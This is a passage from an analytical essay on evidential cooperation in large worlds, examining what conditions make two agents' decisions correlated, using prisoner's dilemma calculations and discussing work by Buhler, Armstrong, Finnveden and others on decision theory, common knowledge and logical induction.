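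So he does not officially assume that accepting superrationality is enough, but his use of the word makes this easy to miss. Assuming that "we" apply superrationality ourselves, he calls another agent superrational if her decision correlates with ours. On that definition, every superrational agent is automatically entangled with us. He also calls a group superrational if its members use similar decision algorithms and take superrational reasoning into account, and he admits that this ignores the complications of individual correlations. When he writes of "superrationalists" elsewhere in the multiverse, a reader may think he means everyone whom the argument would persuade, which is a different and probably much larger set of agents.

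The same gap affects his answer to the worry that people correlate only with close copies of themselves. He observes that EDT agents can have all kinds of values and use all kinds of methods for assigning conditional probabilities. So agents with different values can share a decision theory, but they need not make the same choice. If anything, the variety of methods is a reason to expect different choices, because EDT recommends whatever an agent's conditional probabilities favour.

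Oesterheld's stronger answer is that ECL doesn't need most agents to be correlated with us. Suppose 99.99 per cent of them have no correlation with us on this question. If a billion correlated agents remain, and our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators. ECL could therefore still work even if most agents who accept superrationality are not entangled with us, provided enough of the entangled ones have values different from ours.

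### Agents who cooperate with different groups

Two agents can each be firmly committed to cooperating and still not cooperate with each other. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, agrees that there are strong arguments for superrationality when agents are identical and this is common knowledge. He thinks the reasoning breaks down if they are not identical, or don't know that they are. To show how different agents might cooperate anyway, he imagines a mystical brand, X, that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other, however much they otherwise differ. But an X-bearer need not cooperate with someone who bears Y, even if Y differs from X only in whom it covers.

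Armstrong adds that a common ancestor of all the agents would want them to take every cooperation brand they could get, but agents who evolved separately have no such ancestor. Cooperation brands don't exist either, though he suggests that people who can bind themselves to a course of action could achieve the same result.

He then describes beliefs that could serve the same purpose as a brand. A "linking" is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach, such as that they will decide alike. It is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make decisions that fit it. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe that they will decide alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will decide in opposite ways is not self-confirming, because each player will defect in the hope of collecting 5, and they will then have decided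 alike.

But Armstrong notes that CDT can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, roughly that the other player will maximise her own payoff as if the two decisions were independent. Two players who believe this both defect, which makes the belief true. The game therefore allows at least two self-confirming beliefs, one leading to cooperation and the other to defection. If Alice holds the first and Bob the second, she cooperates and gets nothing. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, so she would avoid this outcome if she knew what sort of agent Bob was.

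Armstrong points out that agents whose positions are not symmetric can also disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, which turns a simple decision into a negotiation. He regards his theory as incomplete without an agreed method of dividing the gains. In ECL, one agent might give every cooperator's values equal weight in the compromise utility function, while another gives more weight to those who can contribute more. Each would think she was cooperating, but they would be in much the same position as bearers of X and Y.

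### Accepting the same theory and choosing differently

A defender of ECL could still argue that accepting superrationality leads agents to become entangled, even if they aren't guaranteed to be entangled from the start. Agents who want the gains from cooperation will try to work out what the other cooperators want, calculate a compromise and act on it. Agents in different circumstances will do different things, but their actions will all follow from the same compromise. This argument is serious because it bases entanglement on the agents' reasoning. But the entanglement is only as strong as the agreement between their estimates of what others want, and between their ideas of a fair compromise.

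A lottery that Hofstadter ran for his readers shows how such estimates can differ. Anyone could submit as many entries as they liked for a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter assumed 10,000 attentive readers and calculated that each should roll a die with 6,667 sides and send in a single entry only if one chosen side came up. Finney rejects superrationality but had tried to follow it in this lottery. He guessed that there were 100,000 participants, gave himself a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering, consulted a book of random numbers and stayed out. He and Hofstadter had applied the same principle to the same game, but their probabilities differed by a factor of fifteen. If all 10,000 readers had used Finney's figure, there would have been a 90 per cent chance that nobody entered.

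Two people who accept superrationality can also make opposite choices. Suppose Carol will cooperate with anyone who accepts it. Dave accepts it too, but he thinks that only a few others who accept it are linked to him and that Carol isn't one of them, so he defects against her. A defender might exclude Dave by limiting the relevant group to those who accept superrationality and also act on it by cooperating, but this defines the group by what its members choose. If Carol knows that another player belongs to it, she knows that he will cooperate whatever she does. Then x and y are both 1, and if she follows EDT she should defect, as she should against a program that always cooperates.

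Gloor's warning that sympathy for superrationality is one small part of a person's reasoning points to the same problem, though a small part could be enough if it alone determined the choice. The differences between Oesterheld's near-copies don't affect how they decide, but other differences may be just as small and still disentangle two agents' choices. Suppose Bob's decision program is an exact copy of Alice's with one added line telling it to defect against her. The two would agree about everything else, including the merits of superrationality, but his choice would no longer vary with hers. She would defect too if she could read that line, but agents in unreachable regions can't inspect each other's programs.

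Ordinary differences of opinion can have the same result. To make a choice, an EDT agent must estimate how likely she and the other player are to be linked, and the rest of her reasoning affects that estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow EDT in Hofstadter's game, and both think an unlinked player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Each should then cooperate if they put the probability of a link above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If Alice puts it at 50 per cent and Bob at 30 per cent, she cooperates, he defects, and she gets nothing, although both have applied the theory correctly.

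## The conditions proposed for entanglement

In that example, Alice and Bob had the same decision theory but different estimates of the probability of a link. Buhler's 2022 account sets out what two agents would need to share to avoid such a mismatch in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It holds that Alice cooperates on superrational grounds if and only if she has enough credence in superrationality and enough credence that she and Bob are decision-entangled. Unless some authority simply tells her that they are entangled, her credence in this depends on how far she believes that

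- she and Bob have compatible decision theories,
- their ways of forming beliefs are entangled, and
- they have seen compatible evidence.

Buhler presents the list as tentative. How much credence is enough depends on the payoffs, through the thresholds already given.

Credence in superrationality is credence in a particular way of calculating. Let p be the probability that Alice cooperates and q the probability that Bob does. In Hofstadter's game, her expected payoff is

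1 + 4q − p − pq.

If she holds q fixed, any increase in p lowers this sum, so she should defect. If she lets q equal p, she gets the sum Hofstadter used for players who randomise alike, and she should cooperate. Buhler describes superrationality as considering the possibility that p and q are equal.

Someone unsure which calculation is right can weigh the two. Suppose Alice has credence s in EDT and 1 − s in CDT, and credence e that she and Bob are linked. In the version of the game where the highest payoff is 4 instead of 5, EDT values cooperating above defecting by 3e − 1, and CDT values it below defecting by 1. If she weights each theory's figure by her credence in that theory, the total is 3se − 1, so she should cooperate only if

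se > 1/3.

A credence of 0.6 in EDT would be enough for her to cooperate if she were sure of the link, as would a credence of 0.5 in the link if she were sure of EDT. But if she has both doubts, the product is 0.3 and she should defect. This is only one way of handling uncertainty about decision theories, but it shows why the credence she needs in either EDT or the link can depend on her credence in the other.

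### Compatible decision theories

Buhler uses "compatible" to mean roughly "similar", and admits that what counts as similar is somewhat arbitrary. Two theories that look very different may be compatible because both allow superrational cooperation, or because neither does. Compatibility also depends on the problem. EDT and FDT are compatible when the players are copies, but may not be when the players only share a gene, since only the EDT agent takes the resulting correlation into account.

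Buhler illustrates a failure of this condition with a player called Hilary, who follows CDT. The other player follows EDT, and both have the same evidence and interpret it in the same way. Hilary defects whatever the evidence suggests about a link between their decisions. If the EDT player takes all their other similarities as proof of a link, she cooperates and gets nothing. Buhler then replaces Hilary with a player who follows EDT, so that the condition holds.

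Oscar Delaney, commenting on Buhler's account, doubted that the concept of compatible theories was useful. Delaney found it simpler to say that entanglement requires both players to use theories that allow superrationality, and worried that under Buhler's wording, any two CDT players would count as entangled just because both happen to defect. Buhler replied that the wording was meant to include some pairs of CDT players, such as an agent and its perfect copy, but not every pair. On this account, compatible theories are therefore necessary for entanglement but not sufficient.

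Delaney also argued that if entanglement is an objective feature of the world, it shouldn't depend on which decision theory someone holds. Buhler agreed that it can't depend on one agent's theory alone, but thought it must depend on how the two agents' theories compare. If someone tells a CDT agent and an EDT agent that they are entangled, the CDT agent still defects and the EDT agent cooperates. Their choices differ, so the claim was false.

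This reply is convincing for agents who are certain to follow their theories. Hilary defects whatever the other player does, so x and y are both 0. The reply is less convincing for people who haven't settled on a theory. Two people undecided between CDT and EDT may be linked through the reasoning they will use to decide. That link requires them to weigh arguments in similar ways, so how they form beliefs also matters.

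### Epistemic entanglement and compatible evidence

In Buhler's next example, John and Arif both follow EDT. John believes that they are entangled, so he cooperates. Arif defects because he thinks that entanglement requires more than compatible decision theories and that the other requirements are not met. Buhler explains this disagreement by distinguishing an agent's decision procedure from its epistemic algorithm, the process that turns its evidence into beliefs.

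Two agents are epistemically entangled if, in the situation they face, their epistemic algorithms give similar outputs for similar inputs and neither agent can change its own algorithm unilaterally. They have compatible evidence if their inputs are similar enough to lead them to the same belief about whether they are entangled.

Suppose again that Alice and Bob both follow EDT and that each will cooperate if their credence in a link exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. They both learn that they made the same choice in an earlier, similar game. Linked players would certainly have made the same choice, while unlinked players would have done so half the time. If Alice began with a credence of 0.3 in the link, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. If Bob began with 0.1, his rises only to about 0.18. Alice therefore cooperates and Bob defects, although they follow the same theory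 and learned the same fact. They differ only in their initial credence in the link, which is part of how each turns evidence into belief.

Now suppose both began at 0.3 and would update in the same way, but only Alice hears about the earlier game. She moves to 0.46 and cooperates, while Bob stays at 0.3 and defects. Their decision theories and ways of forming beliefs match, and only their evidence differs.

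The requirement that neither agent can change its algorithm alone also keeps one agent from exploiting the other. Alice and Bob might have identical algorithms today, but if Alice could replace hers with one that concludes that they are unlinked, she could defect while Bob went on cooperating. Their earlier similarity would then be weak evidence of what he does if she defects. If any such change by Alice is evidence that Bob makes the same change, she gains nothing by it.

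In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers a related case in which an EDT agent can rewrite its decision procedure. He argues that the agent would choose to become a successor that tries to benefit the agents with whom its predecessor was correlated when it made the change, rather than one that cooperates on the basis of its own new correlations. If this is right, agents that can rewrite themselves can still cooperate, provided that their earlier decisions about what to become are correlated. A similar answer may apply to Buhler's requirement, which concerns belief formation, if two agents who can change how they form beliefs are also correlated in whether they do so.

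### What each must believe about the other

Alice's evidence about the link includes what she knows of Bob's beliefs about it. If only she hears about the earlier game and she realises that Bob hasn't, she can work out that his credence is still 0.3 and that he will defect, so she should defect too. If she only suspects that he hasn't heard, her choice depends on how likely she thinks that is. What Bob should do likewise depends on what he thinks Alice believes, including what she believes about him.

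This leads to an infinite regress. For Alice to be confident of the link, she must think that Bob believes in it. Bob will believe in it only if he thinks that Alice does, so she must also think that he thinks she believes in it, and so on. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Knowing each other's estimates is not enough. Suppose there are four equally likely accounts of evolution, exactly one of which is true. Evolution usually produces agents who decide alike on accounts 1 and 4, but not on accounts 2 and 3. Alice can tell from her evidence only whether the true account is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob can tell from his only whether account 4 is true. Each knows what kind of evidence the other has. The true account is account 1.

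Alice is left with accounts 1 and 2, so she puts the probability that evolution produces agents who decide alike at 1/2. Bob is left with 1, 2 and 3, so he puts it at 1/3. Alice can work out Bob's estimate, because it would be 1/3 on either account she considers possible. Bob can work out hers, because it would be 1/2 whichever pair she was left with. They can still disagree, even though each knows the other's estimate, because the estimates aren't common knowledge. Bob can't rule out account 3. If it were true, Alice couldn't rule out account 4, so she wouldn't know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Alice knows his estimate.

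If they could talk, the disagreement would end. Bob would announce 1/3, which would rule out account 4. Alice would then announce 1/2. If account 3 were true, she would know it by then and would announce 0, so Bob would infer from her 1/2 that the truth was account 1 or 2, and he would move to 1/2 as well.

This is an instance of a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. As Tarbush summarises it, if two agents have the same prior probability for an event and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, those updated probabilities must be equal, even if the agents learned different things. So agents don't need compatible evidence to agree when the theorem's assumptions hold. But agents in ECL can't announce their estimates to each other, and agents with separate evolutionary histories have no obvious reason to start from the same prior.

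The agents might still reach agreement by learning more on their own. Finnveden discusses cases in which agents who may be correlated can gather evidence that makes their estimates of the correlation converge, and thinks that seeking evidence then works in a fairly commonsense way. Gathering evidence helps if both agents are likely to find the same things, but evidence that only one of them finds can make matching estimates diverge. If Alice and Bob both estimate the correlation at 0.5 and then only Alice finds a reason to lower her estimate to 0.4, she defects while Bob cooperates.

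If Alice knows that Bob forms beliefs as she does and has the same evidence, she can escape the regress without going through its levels one by one. Whatever she concludes about the link, he will conclude too, including what each thinks the other thinks. Buhler's conditions on beliefs and evidence can therefore largely replace an explicit exchange of opinions. But they don't determine which conclusion the agents reach, since one of Armstrong's self-confirming beliefs leads to cooperation and another leads to defection.

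### Necessary, sufficient or typical

Two agents can meet Buhler's conditions without being duplicates. *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio*, a later essay, points out that they need not share values or memories, and uses "analog" for an agent who is decision-entangled with a given agent. Two perfect copies certainly meet the conditions. For agents who are less alike, it is less clear whether meeting the conditions guarantees that their choices vary together.

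Agents with similar beliefs may still make opposite choices. If Alice puts the link at 0.44 and Bob at 0.42, the threshold of 3/7 (about 0.429) lies between them, so they choose differently. Small differences are harmless only when both agents are well above the threshold or well below it.

Agreement about the link may also not be enough. In Hofstadter's game, Alice needs to estimate r, the probability that Bob would cooperate if they were unlinked. Suppose she and Bob both have a credence of 0.4 in the link, but she puts r at 0.1 and he puts it at 0.9. The credence required for cooperation is then about 0.35 for her and about 0.49 for him, so she cooperates and he defects. Buhler leaves open how an agent should estimate r. This problem doesn't arise in games with additive payoffs, because r then doesn't affect the choice.

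Even in those games, agents with different values may gain and lose by different amounts, though Buhler works with symmetrical payoffs. Suppose that helping costs Alice and Bob 1 unit each, but she would gain 100 from his help and he would gain only 3 from hers. Alice needs a credence of just over 1 per cent in the link, and Bob needs more than 33 per cent. If both put it at 20 per cent, she has reason to help and he doesn't, even though they have the same theory, the same way of forming beliefs and the same evidence. If Alice knows his stakes, she can predict his refusal, and she no longer has reason to help him in the hope that he will do the same. The conditions are therefore closer to sufficient if they also require the agents to agree about everything else that affects the choice and to face comparable stakes.

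The number of conditions matters too, because Alice must be confident of all of them together. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that their decision theories are compatible, 70 per cent confident that they are epistemically entangled if so, and 70 per cent confident that their evidence is compatible if both of those hold. Her confidence in all three is about 34 per cent, which is below 3/7. With 80 per cent for each, it is about 51 per cent and she should cooperate. In Oesterheld's trade between the agent who cares about suffering and the agent who cares about art, 22 per cent for each would be enough, because the required credence is so low. (This treats meeting the conditions as the only way for the two to be linked.)

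Whether the conditions are necessary depends partly on how one reads them. If "compatible" decision theories means theories that make two agents' choices vary together, then entangled agents have compatible theories by definition. The condition is informative only if Alice can check it without already knowing whether the choices vary together. If the conditions instead require similar theories, similar belief formation and similar evidence, they are easier to check, but there seem to be exceptions.

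Computer programs that can inspect each other are one kind of exception. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. They used provability logic to build programs that cooperate with each other without having identical code, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The programs don't need to resemble each other closely, because if one were going to defect, its code would be different and the other could respond to the difference. Agents in unreachable regions can't inspect each other, so Alice has to infer what a distant agent will do from how much it is like her. Buhler's conditions are meant for this situation.

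### The same beliefs by different routes

Another possible exception, which doesn't require inspection, led to a disagreement in the comments on Buhler's account. A commenter asked why anyone should discuss epistemic algorithms, when decision theorists and game theorists normally take agents' beliefs as given. Suppose Alice and Bob form beliefs in completely different ways from completely different evidence, but arrive at the same set of beliefs, b. Both then apply the same decision procedure, D, and b includes the belief that they share their beliefs and procedure. If D is EDT or FDT, they will both cooperate, and the commenter thought that they should, so how they came to believe b appears to make no difference.

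The commenter conceded that, in practice, two agents will usually need similar methods and similar evidence to arrive at the right kind of b, and that any change in Alice's beliefs that leads her to defect must also make it much more likely that Bob defects. The commenter regarded this second condition as an assumption about how the agents' decisions are linked, and didn't see why an epistemic algorithm, in the usual sense, would modify itself in that way.

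Buhler replied that believing in a dependence doesn't create one. Suppose Bob is a program that always cooperates and Alice believes that her decision is entangled with his. Given that belief, she should cooperate. But the belief is false, and if she realised this, she would defect and do better. Similarly, two people may both believe that they should cooperate although neither would have acted differently if the other had believed the opposite. Buhler holds that how they came to their beliefs determines whether their choices depend on each other.

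The program is not a counterexample to the commenter's claim. In the commenter's case, Alice is right to think that the other agent has her beliefs and her procedure, but she is wrong to think this of a program that always cooperates, because it doesn't apply D to b. The example shows that a false belief in a link can cost her money, which is consistent with the commenter's claim.

Buhler's point about what would happen if one of them believed the opposite is harder to answer. Alice might defect in the commenter's case for either of two reasons. She might keep b and find that D recommends defecting. Bob has the same beliefs and procedure, so he would defect too. Or she might come to believe something other than b, perhaps because of a doubt that would never occur to Bob. He would then still believe b and would cooperate if D recommends it. The commenter's argument relies on the first possibility,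 but Buhler is worried about the second.

The right comparison for an EDT agent depends on what she already knows. If Alice has finished forming her beliefs and knows that Bob has the same ones, she is uncertain only about what D recommends. Her evidence and methods have no further bearing on the choice. She can take x to be 1 and y to be 0.

If she is still working out whether she and Bob are linked, it is harder for her to ignore the history. Suppose she is sure that Bob will cooperate if she does. If she defects, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it will be because of some private doubt, in which case he will cooperate anyway, and a 30 per cent chance that it will be because D recommends defecting to both of them. Then x is 1 and y is 0.7, so cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 3.8. If the chance that her defection would come from a private doubt were only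 30 per cent, defecting would be worth 2.2 and she should cooperate. At 50 per cent, the two options are worth the same. How she and Bob form beliefs matters because it affects how likely each is to have a thought that the other doesn't.

By the end of the exchange, Buhler thought the two of them mostly agreed but were using incompatible definitions. Both accept that similar beliefs usually come from similar methods and evidence, and both require that neither agent be free to change its beliefs alone. The commenter treats this requirement as part of what it means for two decisions to be linked, whereas Buhler includes it in the definition of epistemic entanglement.

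The classification has some practical importance. Buhler thinks the commenter's description of the problem is open to misuse, because it is easy to argue that very different agents might converge on the same decision theory. It is much harder to argue that they would also be unable to revise their beliefs independently. Someone who argues only for the weaker claim and then assumes the stronger one will overestimate how many agents are entangled.

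Defining the link by shared beliefs also leaves Alice with the questions that Buhler raises. She can't ask a distant agent whether it believes b, so she has to judge from what she knows about how such agents reason and what they are likely to have learned. The commenter's view does allow a link between agents who reach the same beliefs in unrelated ways. Suppose an alien species arrives at EDT, and at the same estimate of its similarity to humans, by methods that no human would recognise. On the commenter's view, its members could be analogs of a human who has reached the same conclusions. Buhler would also require that the two ways of forming beliefs respond alike to similar evidence in the situation at hand, and that neither could change without the other.

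## Whether the correlation lies in the world or in the agents' beliefs

Buhler and the commenter disagreed about belief formation, but both wrote as if Alice could be right or wrong about whether her decision and Bob's depend on each other. Buhler makes this assumption explicit. On his view, facts about two agents determine whether their decisions are entangled, and nobody's interpretation can change that. On the rival view, the link consists of Alice's probabilities. She doesn't yet know what her decision procedure or Bob's will output, but she thinks some combinations of outputs are more likely than others. If she gives most of her probability to combinations in which the outputs match, the decisions are linked for her, and there is no further fact about whether they are linked for her to discover.

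Buhler grants that the assumption is controversial but thinks his conclusions would be the same without it, a claim that *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio* repeats in a footnote. He adds only that an objective link may still depend heavily on the two agents' subjective states. The calculation in *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* supports the claim better, because Alice's choice there depends only on the payoffs and the probabilities x and y. She should make the same choice whether we read x − y as her confidence that an objective link exists or hold that the two probabilities are all there is.

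Buhler's claim therefore holds for one agent's choice at a given moment. It also holds for his example in which Alice mistakenly believes she is linked to a program that always cooperates, because reading the program's code would correct her on either view.

The claim is harder to defend when two agents disagree even though neither has overlooked anything. Suppose Alice and Bob have studied each other's reasoning as thoroughly as they can and still assign different values to x and y. If entanglement is objective, one of them may be closer to the truth, and more evidence should help show which. If it is subjective, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and they may never agree, however much they study. Entanglement can still be fragile on the subjective view, as Buhler believes, but for an additional reason that his conditions don't include.

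### Why two well-informed agents can see different links

A contributor to the online debate about acausal trade works out this reason in detail, using the example of two programs, Alice and Bob, that know each other's code. They are about equally complex, so neither can easily predict the other. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar logical structure, or that the same training algorithm produced both. She still doesn't know what either will output, but she now thinks it more likely that their outputs will match. If she follows EDT, this belief can be enough to make her cooperate.

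Bob may examine the same two programs and see no connection. For example, they might assign these probabilities:

| Outcome | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Only Alice cooperates | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Only Bob cooperates | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Alice and Bob both think each program has an even chance of cooperating. They disagree only about how strongly the outputs are correlated. For Alice, x is 0.8 and y is 0.2, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. For Bob, both probabilities are 0.5, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3. So Alice cooperates, Bob defects, and Alice gets nothing.

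The contributor doubts that further study would show which of them was right, because of what x and y are conditional on. Some suppositions have definite consequences. For example, a good enough mathematician could in principle calculate what would have happened under different laws of physics. It is harder to say whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9. The digit isn't 9, so the supposition contradicts the mathematics that one would use to work out the answer. Someone who had seen a proof that a 9 there would make the theorem false would answer "false", while someone who had seen no such proof might say 50 per cent. The answer depends on how much of mathematics one holds fixed, and no particular amount seems to be the correct one.

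The same is true of Alice's choice. Her program's output is a mathematical fact, although she doesn't know it yet. If the program will output "cooperate", then y is a probability conditional on it outputting something else, which is mathematically impossible.

Agents handle such suppositions with rules of thumb learned from experience, much as mathematicians develop a sense of which approaches are promising. Logical induction, a formal model of this process, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, using a market of simple trading rules in which the rules that predict well gain influence. A proof or disproof eventually settles a prediction about an ordinary mathematical statement, but a prediction about what follows from a supposition is more like a bet that lapses if the supposition turns out false. If Alice cooperates, she may find out whether Bob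 did too, but she never finds out what he would have done if she had defected.

All probabilities are subjective in the ordinary sense that they depend on what someone has observed, but the contributor's claim about correlations is narrower. Experience will push two capable agents towards the same beliefs about mathematical facts, because whichever of them is wrong will encounter evidence against their belief. It does this much less for beliefs about suppositions that never come true, so two agents could be equally good at predicting facts and still disagree about x and y.

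This gap in the feedback can keep an agent from cooperating. Suppose Alice plays many programs like Bob's and learns each time what the other did. If she starts out believing that x is 0.2 and y is 0.1, she defects, because she expects 1.4 from defecting and only 0.6 from cooperating. The other programs nearly always defect too, which confirms her value for y. She never sees what happens when she cooperates, so nothing corrects her value for x. The contributor notes that logical inductors with unfavourable starting points can remain in this state forever, even while their beliefs about real mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. The feedback is weaker still in ECL, where Alice never learns what distant agents did and has to rely on rules of thumb learned from nearer agents.

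### Cooperation that needs both agents to see the link

The contributor describes how such a disagreement could prevent a deal. Alice considers making a binding commitment that she thinks Bob might welcome, but she predicts from her rules of thumb that he would respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob has meanwhile concluded that he would reciprocate if she did. They fail to cooperate, and the same thing can happen again, because both predictions were about what would happen if she made the commitment and so neither of them learns from the failure.

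Alice could try to account for how Bob assesses correlations. If she expects him to see no link, she should lower x to avoid cooperating alone. But this only replaces her loss with mutual defection. Her estimate of how Bob would react is also conditional on her own choice, so it faces the original difficulty.

Even agents who can talk to each other may not settle the matter by talking. Suppose Alice tells Bob, "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob learns only that her program outputs this sentence. He still has to judge whether saying "coconut" would make her cooperate, and his rules of thumb may lead him to a different conclusion from hers. Humans manage to rely on one another's promises, but they have similar brains, learned language together, and have long been under pressure to coordinate.

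Proofs look more promising, since Barasz, Christiano and colleagues built programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. But an agent that runs on rules of thumb must first judge whether rewriting itself to do this would turn out well, which is another prediction about what follows from its own choice. Alice could also cooperate at random now and then to see what happens. This would correct her value for x if Bob reciprocates, but she gives up some payoff to do it, and an occasional random defection could destroy existing cooperation. Such experiments don't help in ECL, because she can't observe the result.

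A commenter on the argument suggests that Alice and Bob could both commit to following the results of a third computation, whatever it recommends. The commenter calls this computation a contract, or an adjudicator if it is an agent in its own right. Alice and Bob would then not need to agree about how their own programs are correlated, and each could know the adjudicator thoroughly without knowing much about the other. But they would still have to pick the same adjudicator, and each would need some reason to think the other had committed to it, which is close to the original problem for agents who can't communicate.

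The contributor is nevertheless mildly optimistic, and puts the chance that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20 per cent, assuming that coordinating is their only aim. If a fairly small core of rules of thumb were the most efficient way to predict mathematics up to a certain level of complexity, agents capable enough to find it would agree about all the correlations that matter in practice. The contributor suspects that no such clear core exists, but expects distant agents to converge on the methods that work more often than others, closely enough to begin cooperating. However, as programs become more complex, the number of possible interactions between them may grow much faster than the number of observations, so that experience supports a smaller share of an agent's beliefs about correlations.

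This reasoning is more reassuring for some pairs of agents than for others. Experience strongly supports an agent's belief that a near-copy will act as she does, and any capable agent would probably share that belief. Experience provides much less evidence about how a human's decision correlates with that of an alien with different values, so disagreement is most likely about the pairs that ECL most depends on.

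### What learning does to the link

On either view, the link changes as Alice learns more about Bob. It disappears once she knows for certain what he chose, however alike they are, because an EDT agent can't influence what she already knows. Suppose x is 0.8 and y is 0.2. If Alice then learns that Bob has cooperated, both probabilities become 1, and she should defect and collect 5. If she learns that he has defected, both become 0, and she should again defect.

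News about how similar Bob is to Alice can strengthen or weaken the link. Finnveden measures an agent's influence by the same difference, x − y, and proves that such news leaves it unchanged on average, provided that the agent's own choice is no evidence about what the news will be. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Each can also press a button that shows "true" or "false". Their influence on each other is 0.5 if it shows "true" and 0.1 if it shows "false". Paying is worth $3 times the influence, minus the $1 paid, so on average it gains Alice 50 cents after "true" and loses her 70 cents after "false".

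Suppose both results are equally likely. Before anyone presses the button, the influence is 0.3, and paying loses 10 cents on average. If Alice instead adopts the policy of pressing the button and paying only if it shows "true", she gains 25 cents on average before the price of pressing, so she should press if that costs less than 25 cents. If "true" were 90 per cent likely, she would gain 38 cents by paying without looking and 45 cents by looking first, so the information would be worth up to 7 cents. Finnveden concludes that agents in symmetrical positions will always pay for evidence about their correlation if it is cheap enough and could change their decision.

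This distinction explains a puzzle that a contributor raises in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. Learning a lot about a partner seems to help in ordinary acausal trade but hurt in ECL, and the contributor suspects that the two cases involve learning different kinds of things. A trader wants to know how her partner's choice responds to her own, which is information about x and y. An agent in ECL can also use that information, but she loses her influence if she learns what her partner has chosen.

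Finnveden's button might report which algorithm Bob runs, which is an ordinary fact. Or it might report what Alice would conclude after more reflection, if she already knows both algorithms but is unsure how to derive a probability from them. Finnveden warns that this second interpretation raises problems that standard methods for handling uncertainty don't solve. This interpretation also assumes that reflection would lead Alice and Bob to the same answer. If correlations are subjective, her button could show "true" while his shows "false", and she would pay a dollar to someone who sends nothing back. Gathering evidence brings agents closer to agreement about each other's algorithms, but it may not bring them closer to agreement about what those algorithms imply.

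When agents know different things, one can also influence another without being influenced in return. If Alice and Bob assigned the same probabilities to every combination of choices, her choice would be evidence about his only if his were also evidence about hers. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay to benefit the person on their right after learning what that person did. Each has little influence over the neighbour whose choice they have seen and more over the other neighbour, so Alice can influence Bob, Bob can influence Carol, and Carol can influence Alice. Alice should help Carol, because doing so is evidence that Bob will help Alice. Finnveden argues that in such cases Alice should investigate who would think they can influence her, and that she has no separate reason to find out whom she can influence.

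### Knowing one's own motives

Alice can also weaken the link by learning about herself. This is the basis of the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s to show that EDT doesn't give bad advice in cases like the smoking lesion. Before she decides, an agent can notice the desire that the lesion causes, the "tickle". Once she knows she has this desire, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion. She can therefore smoke, as CDT recommends.

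The same reasoning can undermine cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob definitely share a gene that makes people either generous or selfish, with equal probability. Generous people cooperate 90 per cent of the time and selfish people 10 per cent. If Alice knows nothing about her own character, x is 0.82 and y is 0.18, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. If she then notices that she is generous, she knows that Bob is too, and x and y are both 0.9. Cooperating is now worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, so learning that they are both generous gives her a reason to defect.

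At that point EDT and CDT agree. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the two theories define independence between the states in a decision table and the agent's acts differently. EDT requires that the act be no evidence about the state, while CDT requires that it have no effect on the state. Agents can't affect the choices of distant agents, so CDT's requirement is always met. If Alice's knowledge of her motives also makes her act no evidence about Bob's choice, the dominance argument for defecting applies under both theories.

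The reply to the tickle defence is that an agent can know her motives without knowing what she will decide. Suppose Alice is a perfect copy of Bob and knows all her own desires and beliefs. She still has to work out what to do. Until she has finished, x is 1 and y is 0, because his reasoning will lead to the same decision as hers. The tickle defence removes correlations that arise only through motives she can notice, but not a correlation that comes from carrying out the same reasoning.

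This reply matters a good deal for ECL, since agents in unconnected regions share no genes or upbringing, so any link between them has to depend on their reasoning. But it helps less when two agents' reasoning is only partly alike. Suppose Alice and Bob reason in the same way up to the conclusion that they should cooperate if a link is likely enough, and then estimate that likelihood by unrelated methods. Once Alice has reached the shared conclusion, she can infer that Bob has reached it too, and her final choice depends on steps that are hers alone. The shared reasoning then acts like a tickle. Her choice is evidence about Bob's only to the extent that she sees a correlation between her remaining steps and his, and well-informed agents may disagree about that correlation.

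In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), two people each submit a policy to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each policy observes a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, so the players don't have to judge their similarity themselves. In one example, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Each policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than a threshold. That difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, so two policies with a threshold of 1 always cooperate. If one player lowers her threshold to 0.9, her policy defects 20 per cent of the time, which raises her expected payoff by 0.2, but the other policy now defects 10 per cent of the time, which lowers it by 0.3. The main theorem is that, with a suitable measure of difference,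 this single number can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code can support. In experiments on a more complex version of the game, neural networks first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, while networks without that training generally ended in mutual defection. In this setting, a player who changes her policy also changes the signal that the other policy receives, so even a CDT agent has reason to submit a cooperative policy. Agents in ECL receive no such signal from each other.

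## The case that entanglement follows shared origin and shared values

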